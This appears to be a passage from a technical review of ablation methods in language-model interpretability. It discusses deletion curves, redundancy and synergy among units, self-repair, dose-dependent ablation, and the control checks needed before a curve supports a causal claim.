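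They then tried to override the prompt by zeroing one group and amplifying another. For example, amplifying the group for Nigeria when the prompt asks for China's capital should produce "Abuja". The table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer.

| Questions | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
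| Changing verbs (past tense, synonym and so on) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

A few groups were enough to control facts about countries, but mostly not enough for verbs. The verbs may depend on more units, or the method may have missed the right ones. Deng and colleagues suspect the method is at fault for two verbs, "possess" and "sink", which failed both as the original and as the new concept. They also considered only the five most active features at each word in each layer, and dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Two or three groups can contain many features, so the result is better evidence of how features act together than of how few are involved.

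Behaviour is far more concentrated in a puzzle-solving transformer. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examines boards with two cells that each allow only one digit. Setting the neuron or neurons for one cell to their mean lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose by 0.66, so the damage was specific to one decision. The puzzle's fixed rules may favour such dedicated neurons, and few behaviours in ordinary language divide so neatly.

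### Concentrated control and widespread information

Zhao and colleagues studied how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment. They started with eight models and analysed the five that performed well enough. For each qualifying combination of model and input type (speech, a transcript, or both), they selected one set of neurons that fired more often for healthy speakers and another that fired more often for impaired speakers. Each of the 24 sets contained 0.5% of the MLP neurons in the part of the model that produces the answer. They zeroed the neurons in each set and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer.

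The output measure was the log-odds, the logit for "impaired" minus the logit for "healthy". In the four strongest cases, ablation shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6 per recording, which multiplies or divides the odds by 5 to 13. Ablating the matched random sets shifted the log-odds by at most 0.17 on average, a factor of about 1.2. The neurons in the four strongest cases also had a larger effect than other equally active neurons, so high activity alone does not explain the result.

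Only seven of the 24 sets passed the full statistical test, and they came from three of the five models. In the other two models, control may be more widely spread, or it may depend on neurons that the selection missed. The neurons were selected by how often they fired, which does not measure causal effect.

Information about the diagnosis, by contrast, was available nearly everywhere. A neuron can carry this information even if later layers don't use it, and a classifier can combine many weak signals. Suppose the two groups' mean activations differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in each of 100 independent neurons. A classifier would rank a random impaired speaker above a random healthy one 56% of the time using one neuron and 92% of the time using all 100, even if the model itself used none of them.

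Zhao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on small numbers of neurons and scored them by AUC, the same ranking probability. With eight neurons, classifiers using the top-ranked neurons scored 0.118 higher on average than those using random neurons. The gap was 0.041 with 32 neurons and almost zero with a few hundred. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but we would expect this trend if random neurons each carried a little of the same information.

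The opposite also seems to occur, where a neuron influences the output without carrying information. For example, a neuron that adds 2 to the log-odds of "healthy" for every speaker doesn't help distinguish healthy speakers from impaired ones, but removing it multiplies the odds of "impaired" by about seven. Zhao and colleagues tested for such constant shifts in the four strongest cases.

| Model and input | Share of the change due to a constant shift | Correlation of speakers' order before and after | Change in AUC |
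|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | 91% | 0.93 | −0.059 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech | 89% | 0.95 | −0.040 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech and transcript | 89% | 0.96 | +0.001 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | 61% | 0.94 | 0.000 |

The ablation mostly moved every recording towards the same verdict and kept the speakers in nearly the same order. Control is highly concentrated in these neurons if we count changed verdicts, but removing them does little or no harm to the model's ability to tell impaired speakers from healthy ones. A deletion curve for the verdicts could therefore fall sharply while a curve for AUC stayed almost flat.

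Using zero as the replacement value may partly explain this, because it also removes each neuron's average contribution, which acts like a constant. If most of the shift disappeared under mean ablation, which keeps that average, these neurons would seem to add a fixed preference for one verdict more than they help evaluate the evidence.

### One unit or one direction

A behaviour can also look distributed because many units output the same signal. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which part of each MLP block consists of explicit logical units. Each unit computes how strongly "A and B" or "A and not B" holds, where A and B are properties of the current word. One readable unit in the first layer separates function words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, from content words.

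Ablating this unit changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. A difference of 0.001 nats changes the probability of the right word by about a tenth of a percent, so the unit is irrelevant by this test.

Oskin then removed the direction associated with the unit. A layer's output is a vector h, and a direction is a vector v of length 1. Removing the direction means replacing h with

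h′ = h − (h · v) v,

which deletes whatever part of h points along v, regardless of which units put it there. This cost 148 times as much as removing a random direction. The direction associated with a second unit, one that detects sentence boundaries, cost 228 times as much as a random one.

The two results are compatible if many units write along v. If 100 units each contribute 1% of the signal, ablating one unit removes 1% of it, while ablating v removes all of it. The feature is spread over many units but lies in one direction, so if we rotated the coordinates to make v an axis, a single unit of the new basis would carry the feature. Oskin concludes that experimenters should ablate directions in a redundant network, because ablating units understates importance.

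This advice has a limit, because a direction chosen freely enough can make almost any behaviour look concentrated. For example, the logit difference between two answers depends on a single direction in the last layer, the output weights of the right answer minus those of the wrong one. Removing that direction after the final normalisation sets the difference to zero in every language model, so the result is not evidence of how the model reached its answer. Oskin's directions are more informative because they come from the first layer and he compared them with random ones. But a ratio of 148 does not show that the damage was large, because removing one random direction from the layer's 768-dimensional output probably has very little effect.

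In the same network, the answer also depends on the layer. Removing all the logical units in the first layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, while removing those in any single deeper layer raised it only a little. Removing the logical units in every layer raised it by 5.16 nats, but removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised it by 4.63, so most of that damage was not specific to logic. The model is small and its MLP blocks are unusual, so Oskin's result may not carry over to standard models.

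Oskin's result is also consistent with the agreement circuit in Llama. Arora and colleagues removed hundreds of neurons together and measured one grammatical choice, whereas Oskin removed one unit and measured predictions in general. To compare the two, one would rank the units in Oskin's model by how much they write along v, remove them cumulatively, and count how many must be removed to do as much damage as removing v.

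### Removing heads in order of synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, ranked attention heads by how they share information instead of by their individual effects. Two heads are redundant to the extent that either one provides the same information, and synergistic to the extent that information is available only from both together, just as depth perception needs both eyes.

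To estimate this, they recorded the size of each head's output while the model wrote 100 tokens in response to prompts about grammar, arithmetic, common sense and other topics. For every pair of heads, they calculated how much information about the pair's next state was synergistic and how much was redundant, then averaged each amount over all the pairs that included a given head to get two scores for that head. They ranked the heads on each score and used the difference between the two ranks to order them from most synergistic to most redundant. The most synergistic heads were mainly in the middle layers.

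They then ablated heads cumulatively in this order and compared the curve with those from five random orders. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and ablated models' next-token predictions. Both models received the text that the original had written, so an early mistake could not carry over into later predictions. In all four models, removing synergistic units first changed the predictions more than random removal did. The units were heads in three of the models and experts in the fourth, a mixture-of-experts model.

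In a second test, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads. This reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to the most redundant heads did the least harm. They suggest that earlier studies found middle layers unnecessary because their tasks didn't require the model to combine much information. If so, the same heads could be unnecessary for one behaviour and essential for another.

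These experiments show that synergistic heads matter more than the average head. They don't show that a few heads carry a behaviour, because a quarter of all heads is a large set. Depth could also explain the result, since removing heads in synergistic order takes out mostly middle-layer heads first, while removing them in random order draws from every layer. A control that removed as many random heads from each layer as the synergistic order does, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, would separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

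The synergy score uses only the overall size of each head's output, taken from recorded activity. Two heads can therefore have a high synergy score without depending on each other to produce the answer.

### Five meanings of "distributed"

Several arrangements inside a network could produce a gradual deletion curve. Each of the studies above suggests one, and a further experiment should give a different result for each.

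| What "distributed" can mean | Example | Measurement | Result that would support this meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinates cut across the units that do the work | MLP outputs in Llama | Draw the same curve for neurons | The neuron curve is much steeper |
| Many units contain the information, but few control the answer | Diagnosis from speech | Train a classifier on random units, then ablate those units | The classifier works well, but ablation changes little |
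| Many units write one shared signal | Word types in Oskin's model | Remove the direction, then remove the units that write it cumulatively | Removing the direction does great damage, but the units' curve falls slowly |
| Units work only in combination | Possibly the synergistic heads | Ablate heads singly and in pairs, with controls from the same layers | Joint effects differ from the sum of single effects |
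| Several units can do the same job | Possibly the heads pruned in 2019 | Ablate the heads that survived pruning and restore the others | The restored heads keep the behaviour going |

The meanings can also overlap. Units that write one shared signal may be able to compensate for each other's removal, or the signal may weaken a little with every unit removed. Removing the direction destroys the signal in both cases, so only the cumulative curve for the units can distinguish them. The curve stays flat at first if the remaining units can sustain the signal, and falls from the first removal if every unit contributes.

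## How do redundancy and cooperation between units change the curve?

When units act independently, their single ablation effects determine the whole curve, as in the five-unit networks A and B. The pairwise interaction measures how far two units depart from independence:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}).

A positive value means removing both units does more damage than the sum of their individual effects, which is a sign of redundancy. A negative value means the two removals cause some of the same damage.

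### Two circuits with five units

Suppose a network has five units. Three do nothing, and either of the other two, P and Q, can supply the whole output. Removing P or Q alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two individual effects, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

All five units have a single effect of 0, so ranking them by single ablation gives an arbitrary order. If P and Q come first, the output goes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the deletion area is 0.2 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.3. If either comes last, the output stays at 1 until the final removal and the area is 0.9. The average over all orders is 0.7. A researcher could call the same behaviour concentrated or distributed depending on how the software breaks ties.

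Now suppose the output needs both P and Q. Each has a single effect of 1 and their joint effect is also 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Single ablation ranks both above the inert units. The first removal destroys the output, so the deletion area is 0.1.

### Reading deletion and retention together

The table adds a third circuit, in which P does everything and Q is inert. All three rankings put P first and Q second.

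| Circuit | Interaction of P and Q | Deletion area | Retention area | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P does everything | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Both needed | −1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Distinguishing the three circuits requires both curves. The deletion curve is the same whether P produces the output alone or only together with Q. The retention curve is the same whether P produces the output alone or has a duplicate, because keeping P restores the whole output in both cases.

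The sum of the areas is informative for a simple reason. Let D(k) be the normalised output with the top k units removed and R(k) the output with only those units kept. Removing the top k costs 1 − D(k), removing all the others costs 1 − R(k), and removing everything costs 1. Treating the two groups as two large units, their interaction is

1 − [1 − D(k)] − [1 − R(k)] = D(k) + R(k) − 1.

A sum of areas above 1 therefore means that, on average, the top-ranked units and the rest are redundant with each other, while a sum below 1 means that they mostly depend on each other.

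The two areas can sum to exactly 1 even when units are not independent. Suppose any two of three units are enough for the full output, and two more units are inert. Removing any one unit leaves the output unchanged, and keeping only one restores none of it, so the areas are 0.3 and 0.7. Each pair of the three active units has an interaction of 1, but the three-way interaction (what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the single effects and pairwise interactions) is −2, so their contributions to the sum cancel.

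*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for the information that several sources carry about a target. Its average redundancy adds up what each source reveals alone, and its average vulnerability adds up what would be lost without each source. Both sums are divided by what all the sources reveal together. Three identical copies of the target have a redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0, while three bits that determine the target only in combination have the reverse. Information available from any two of three sources, but from no single one, scores 0 on both. The number of measurements needed grows only linearly with the number of sources. Both averages describe information in recorded activity, so they can't replace ablation as a test of what the network uses.

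The same problem affects circuits made of connections. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND gates, which need all their inputs; OR gates, which need any one of them; and ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute independently. Corrupting connections in an intact run misses inputs of an OR gate, just as removing single units does, while restoring connections in a corrupted run misses inputs of an AND gate.

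In a circuit with one AND gate, one OR gate and one ADDER gate, each with three incoming connections, all nine connections matter. The smallest set that preserves the behaviour contains all the AND and ADDER connections and one OR connection. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains all the OR and ADDER connections and one AND connection. Each set has seven connections, so each leaves out two that matter.

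### Self-repair

In the circuit where either unit suffices, Q does the same thing whether or not P is present. In self-repair, by contrast, later units change their activity after an ablation and restore part of the lost output. Researchers first reported this in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect-object identification, where "backup" heads seemed to take over from the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output.

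*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the most likely token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit after ablating the layer and letting the rest of the network run. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

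Two changes explained the gap. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the most likely token lowered it less. These changes were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most closely related to the direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of this kind of self-repair.

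Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the experiment to single attention heads and ordinary training text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

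Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair in every model family tested. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the effect came from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever remains. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the amplification is 2%. After ablation the logit is 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other unit's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but call this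 a rough indication.

Another part of the repair came from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible varied with the text.

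Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair is a limited problem for finding circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the others that they stand out anyway. It is a bigger problem for cumulative curves, which depend on the order of the units and the size of each drop.

The GPT-2 circuit shows how large the error can be. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers only reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. A deletion curve that starts with the name movers is therefore almost flat at first, and a ranking by single effects may rank the backups low.

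### Was the compensation already there?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later units respond to an ablation by following the same rule they followed in the intact model. These results are usually described as later units reacting to damage. The paper also argues that an ordinary ablation cannot separate the two explanations, because it compares only two states and the experimenter has not controlled how far apart they are.

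They had four language models judge statements true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact asserted. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons responsible for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Suppose such a neuron has activity a on a statement and a′ on its partner. Replacing the activity with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(c − v) / (a′ − a), where c = (a + a′)/2.

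A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 replaces the activity with that on the partner statement. The table gives the doses for a neuron whose activity is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The statement's own activity | 1 | 1 |
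| The midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's activity | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −3 | 3 |

Zeroing therefore pushes the activity past the false value on the true statement, and on the false statement it exaggerates the signal it is supposed to remove. If the activities were 3.1 on the true statement and 2.9 on the false one, the doses would be −30 and 30. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average but not for every pair, and with resampling the dose depends on which other prompt supplies the value.

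Ahmad and colleagues then set the core neurons to several doses and measured the contribution E of 81 later units, which included neurons, channels of attention heads and fixed directions in the weights. To measure a unit's contribution, they gave it the activity it would have on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recorded how much of the preference for the right verdict disappeared. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution followed a straight line:

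E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. For example, a unit with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the intact model, so it opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0, it contributes 0.2. The unit responds to the core neuron in the same way throughout, although an experimenter who saw only these two states would conclude that it had begun to compensate.

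Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Units whose input weights more closely matched the core neuron's output weights tended to have steeper slopes (a rank correlation of 0.73), so the weights can be used to partly predict a unit's slope in advance.

These results suggest that compensating units are already active before other units are removed. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the intervention could reach also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit this account, since the backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and their response grew steadily as more name movers were removed. The dose account could also explain why self-repair looked so noisy in earlier work, where every prompt received a different dose.

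The main practical lesson about self-repair still holds. A single ablation understates what an earlier unit did, because later units' contributions change when it is gone, whether they react to its absence or keep following a fixed rule. A deletion curve also still correctly records what the network outputs under a given replacement. However, comparisons of the amount of repair become doubtful when studies used different replacements. The removals along a curve are also harder to treat as equal steps, because the replacement may change some units more than others.

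The evidence is too narrow to generalise to all language models. Apart from the GPT-2 test, it covers one task and one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. The response was linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and levelled off beyond that range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped activity between similar statements, which need not shrink the residual stream as ordinary ablation often does.

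### A collapse that takes four neurons

Interactions can involve more than two units. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would stop a model from producing language. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activity changed, and set them to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

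In two small Llama models, the search stopped at four neurons. Qin and colleagues then tested every subset of the four.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Testing neurons singly or even in pairs does not reveal the collapse. In the smaller model, measured as prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the four single effects add up to 0.09 nats, while the joint effect is 11.4 nats. No pair has an interaction above 0.04 nats, so almost all of the effect comes from interactions among three or four neurons. A deletion curve shows the collapse as a nearly flat line followed by a cliff, but only if the ranking puts all four neurons near the top.

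In three models with about 70 billion parameters, removing 1,000 neurons ranked by activity or by gradient raised perplexity only modestly, whereas removing three to seven neurons from the noise-based ranking caused a collapse. Across 21 models, the number needed for a collapse ranged from 3 to 45. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the number also varied between two models that describe images. One collapsed after five removals and the other only after 1,200 to 10,600, depending on the object in the picture. Neurons were ranked by activity in the first model and by activity times gradient in the second, so part of the difference may come from the ranking.

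The four neurons may supply a nearly constant signal that later layers need in order to function at all. Setting such a signal to zero could cause a collapse even if it carried no information about the text, so the collapse does not show that language ability resides in these neurons. Qin and colleagues found the same neurons in a given model whatever text they used, including text in other languages, as we would expect if the signal were nearly constant. They got the same result at different numerical precisions, which rules out rounding errors but not this explanation. Replacing the neurons' activity with its mean would be a better test.

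### All subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz ran a comparison of this kind on 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answers multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%. Replacing their activity with values from other questions, or with the mean over those questions, changed almost nothing. The neurons' activity was typically about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 between questions, so zero was far outside its usual range.

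He had chosen the group for its large effect under zero ablation, and it passed several common checks. Zeroing it did far more damage than zeroing random neurons and had almost the same effect on new questions (24%). The neurons' effects were also almost perfectly additive (R² = 0.99), with no detectable interaction between any pair. These checks did not show that the neurons carried information about a particular capital.

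The riddle experiments used a more specific replacement. For a question such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. This made three small models rank "Simba" above "Scar". He tested up to 11 two-step questions per model and measured all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question.

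| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the 12 neurons flip the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| R² of the additive prediction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Pairs with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Flipped questions with two separate sets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Rank correlation of subset effects after rephrasing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
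| Effect on the original question, as a multiple of the logit difference | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect on a different question | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The effects were therefore mostly additive. They carried over to new wordings but hardly to new questions. The models ran at low numerical precision, which may have hidden smaller interactions.

The fourth row shows whether minimal sets are unique. A set is minimal if it flips the answer but no smaller part of it does. In 17 of the 28 flipped cases, Yavuz found at least two minimal sets with no neuron in common, so neither set could be the only circuit for the answer.

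Separate sufficient sets can result from the cutoff at which the answer flips, even when no units are redundant. Suppose each of 12 independent neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the model starts at 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, which gives 495 minimal sets, many pairs of which share no neurons. If it starts at 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, so any two minimal sets share at least four. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate sets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original logit difference was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. He chose the boundary of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the contrast is only suggestive. Plotting the logit difference against the number of neurons avoids the cutoff, and for the *Lion King* question this curve was smooth.

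The study is small, and its selection of candidates favours neurons with strong individual effects. It could easily have missed a group like the one in the Llama collapse, whose members have little effect on their own.

Other behaviours may have a more distinctive circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for connections involved in distinguishing animate from inanimate things. In each of four models, it removed the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, then searched the remaining connections with the same gradient method. The new circuits had a faithfulness close to zero. This is evidence against a second compact circuit, though a different search might still find a backup spread over many connections.

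### Measuring units after others are gone

Testing all subsets is feasible for 12 neurons but not for a whole network, and limiting the size of the subsets doesn't help enough. A model with 1,000 attention heads has about 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. Sampled Shapley values avoid testing every subset, but they average over many removal orders, so they don't show which units back up which.

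Conditional co-ablation, the method proposed by Gong and colleagues, asks a narrower question. The researcher supplies a set S of units already known to matter. The method measures every other unit u twice, once with S intact and once with S removed, and ranks the units by how much their effect grows. In terms of ablation effects, the change is

[Δ(S ∪ {u}) − Δ(S)] − Δ({u}).

If S contains one unit, this is the pairwise interaction. If S contains three, it is the sum of seven terms: u's interactions with each unit in S, with each pair, and with all three. The method obtains the total without measuring each term separately. The full score uses the size of the change across all next-token logits, weighted toward likely tokens, so it does not require a specified right and wrong answer.

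In GPT-2 Small, S contained the three name movers, which left 141 heads to score. Scoring them takes 284 runs per input, two for each head and two shared by all of them. The next table gives the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| What the ranking uses | Probability |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.67 |
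| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in effect after removing them | 0.94 |

The third row is lower than the fourth because a head that was already important can have a large effect after the removal. Subtracting its original effect leaves only the growth. As a control, Gong and colleagues replaced S with 16 other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The probability fell to 0.40, so the growth depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much damage their removal did.

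They also tested whether the eight top-ranked heads caused the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze these eight heads at their original outputs so the heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads. Results were weaker outside this circuit. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

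A measure like the one in the third row may be more useful than growth for a deletion curve, and greedy re-ranking already uses such a measure. Growth is better for explaining a flat stretch of the curve, because it identifies the units that maintained the output.

The remedy is partial because the researcher has to supply S, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If S contains any three of the four Llama neurons, the growth for the fourth is about 11 nats of loss. If S contains only one, the growth for each of the others is below 0.04 nats, which could easily go unnoticed among thousands of neurons.

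## What checks does a curve need before it supports a causal claim?

A deletion curve can fall because the removed units cause the behaviour, but also because removing them damages the network in general, or because of chance in the choice of prompts. The checks in this section help rule out the last two explanations.

### Random sets of equal size

Removing enough units breaks any network, so the curve should be compared with one made by removing units in random order. Without that comparison, a researcher could attribute damage to the top-ranked units that removing any set of the same size would cause.

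Random sets of connections can be too weak a control. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of equally many connections, and every circuit beat all 100. The random connections did not have to link up, so a small random set may contain few complete paths from input to output and would then fail at almost any task. Random sets made of complete paths would be a stricter control.

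### Sets matched by layer, type and activity

Some parts of a network are more fragile than others. If the top-ranked units are mostly in a fragile part, removing them will do more damage than removing random units from the whole network, even if they have no special role in the behaviour.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, controlled for layer by comparing the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. Xu tested three language models with about a billion active parameters each, and removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages. One task was to continue sequences such as the days of the week. On this task, removing the five selected heads from OLMo 1B lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points. But all five were in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average. Most of the drop therefore had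 little to do with which first-layer heads Xu removed.

The selected heads should be compared with several random sets, not just one. On the same task in Pythia 1B, the selected heads produced a loss of 38 points and one random set a loss of 3.4, which suggests an elevenfold difference. When Xu drew ten random sets, the average loss was 21 points, which shrank the difference to less than twofold. The effects of those ten sets ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, nearly double the loss from the selected heads.

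The control should also have the same mix of unit types as the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of all heads and blocks but as much as 41% of a circuit, so an unmatched random set would be almost all heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore draws controls with the same number of each type. Matching can be difficult when a circuit contains most of the blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 20 of them leaves only six for the control.

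Under zero ablation, the random units should also be about as active as the selected ones, as in the audio-language study by Zhao and colleagues. Otherwise, the selected units' higher activity alone could explain the difference in effect.

### Separate prompts for ranking and testing

Choosing the best of several rankings by their test results exaggerates its performance, even if the units were ranked on a separate set of prompts. Suppose ten rankings all give circuits with a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 100 prompts. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 86% by luck alone. On new prompts, it would score about 80%.

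Every choice that depends on results must be made using data that is kept out of the final test. Bayat Makou and colleagues put 70% of their prompts in a training set, 15% in a validation set for choosing how many connections to remove, and 15% in a test set. They chose that number using a mixture of common and rare words, so that it would not favour any of the word groups they planned to compare.

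### Effects on unrelated tasks

A ranking can pass all these checks and still select units that the model needs for almost everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, it lists the top 10% of units. The task's circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of these lists.

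The study measures consistency as the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. It measures specificity by zeroing circuits and recording accuracy on 200 new examples. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is zeroed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is zeroed.

| Units | Ranking | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (points) |
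|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. With integrated gradients, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Replacing heads and blocks with averages instead of zeros gave similarly small gaps between the two, of 1.6 and 6.9 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 units belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A steep deletion curve for such units shows that the task needs them, but is little evidence of how the model does that particular task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, although few neurons recurred across examples.

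An experimenter can use whole curves to test whether units are specific to a task. They remove units in the order found for one task and measure performance on both that task and another. If both curves fall together, the units are not specific to either task.

Specificity can also be a question within one task. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for autoencoder features that detect grammatical errors. They zeroed features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on nearly identical correct ones, and set three requirements:

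- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and more so than after zeroing equally many random features.
- Correct sentences keep almost the same probability.
- The effect is greater on ungrammatical sentences than on correct ones.

One study tested 13 kinds of grammatical error in six models. The first of three requirements held with statistical significance in 59 of the 78 combinations, but all three held in only one. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, zeroing the features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of correct sentences by 0.23. Zeroing random features lowered both by about 0.02. Testing only ungrammatical sentences would have made the original features look like error detectors, even though they affect both kinds of sentence.

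The third requirement is harder to interpret because Hardy and Padó compare the two sentences' probabilities after ablation, not how much each probability changed. The result therefore partly reflects which sentence was more probable before ablation.

### When different inputs give different circuits

Because neuron circuits have low consistency across prompts, a curve averaged over many prompts can make a behaviour look more distributed than it is. If ten prompts each depend on a different single unit, removing those units one at a time lowers the average output by a tenth of its original value each time. The behaviour then looks distributed, although each prompt loses its whole output in one step. To check for this, an experimenter can rank the units separately for each prompt and test each ranking on rephrased versions of that prompt.

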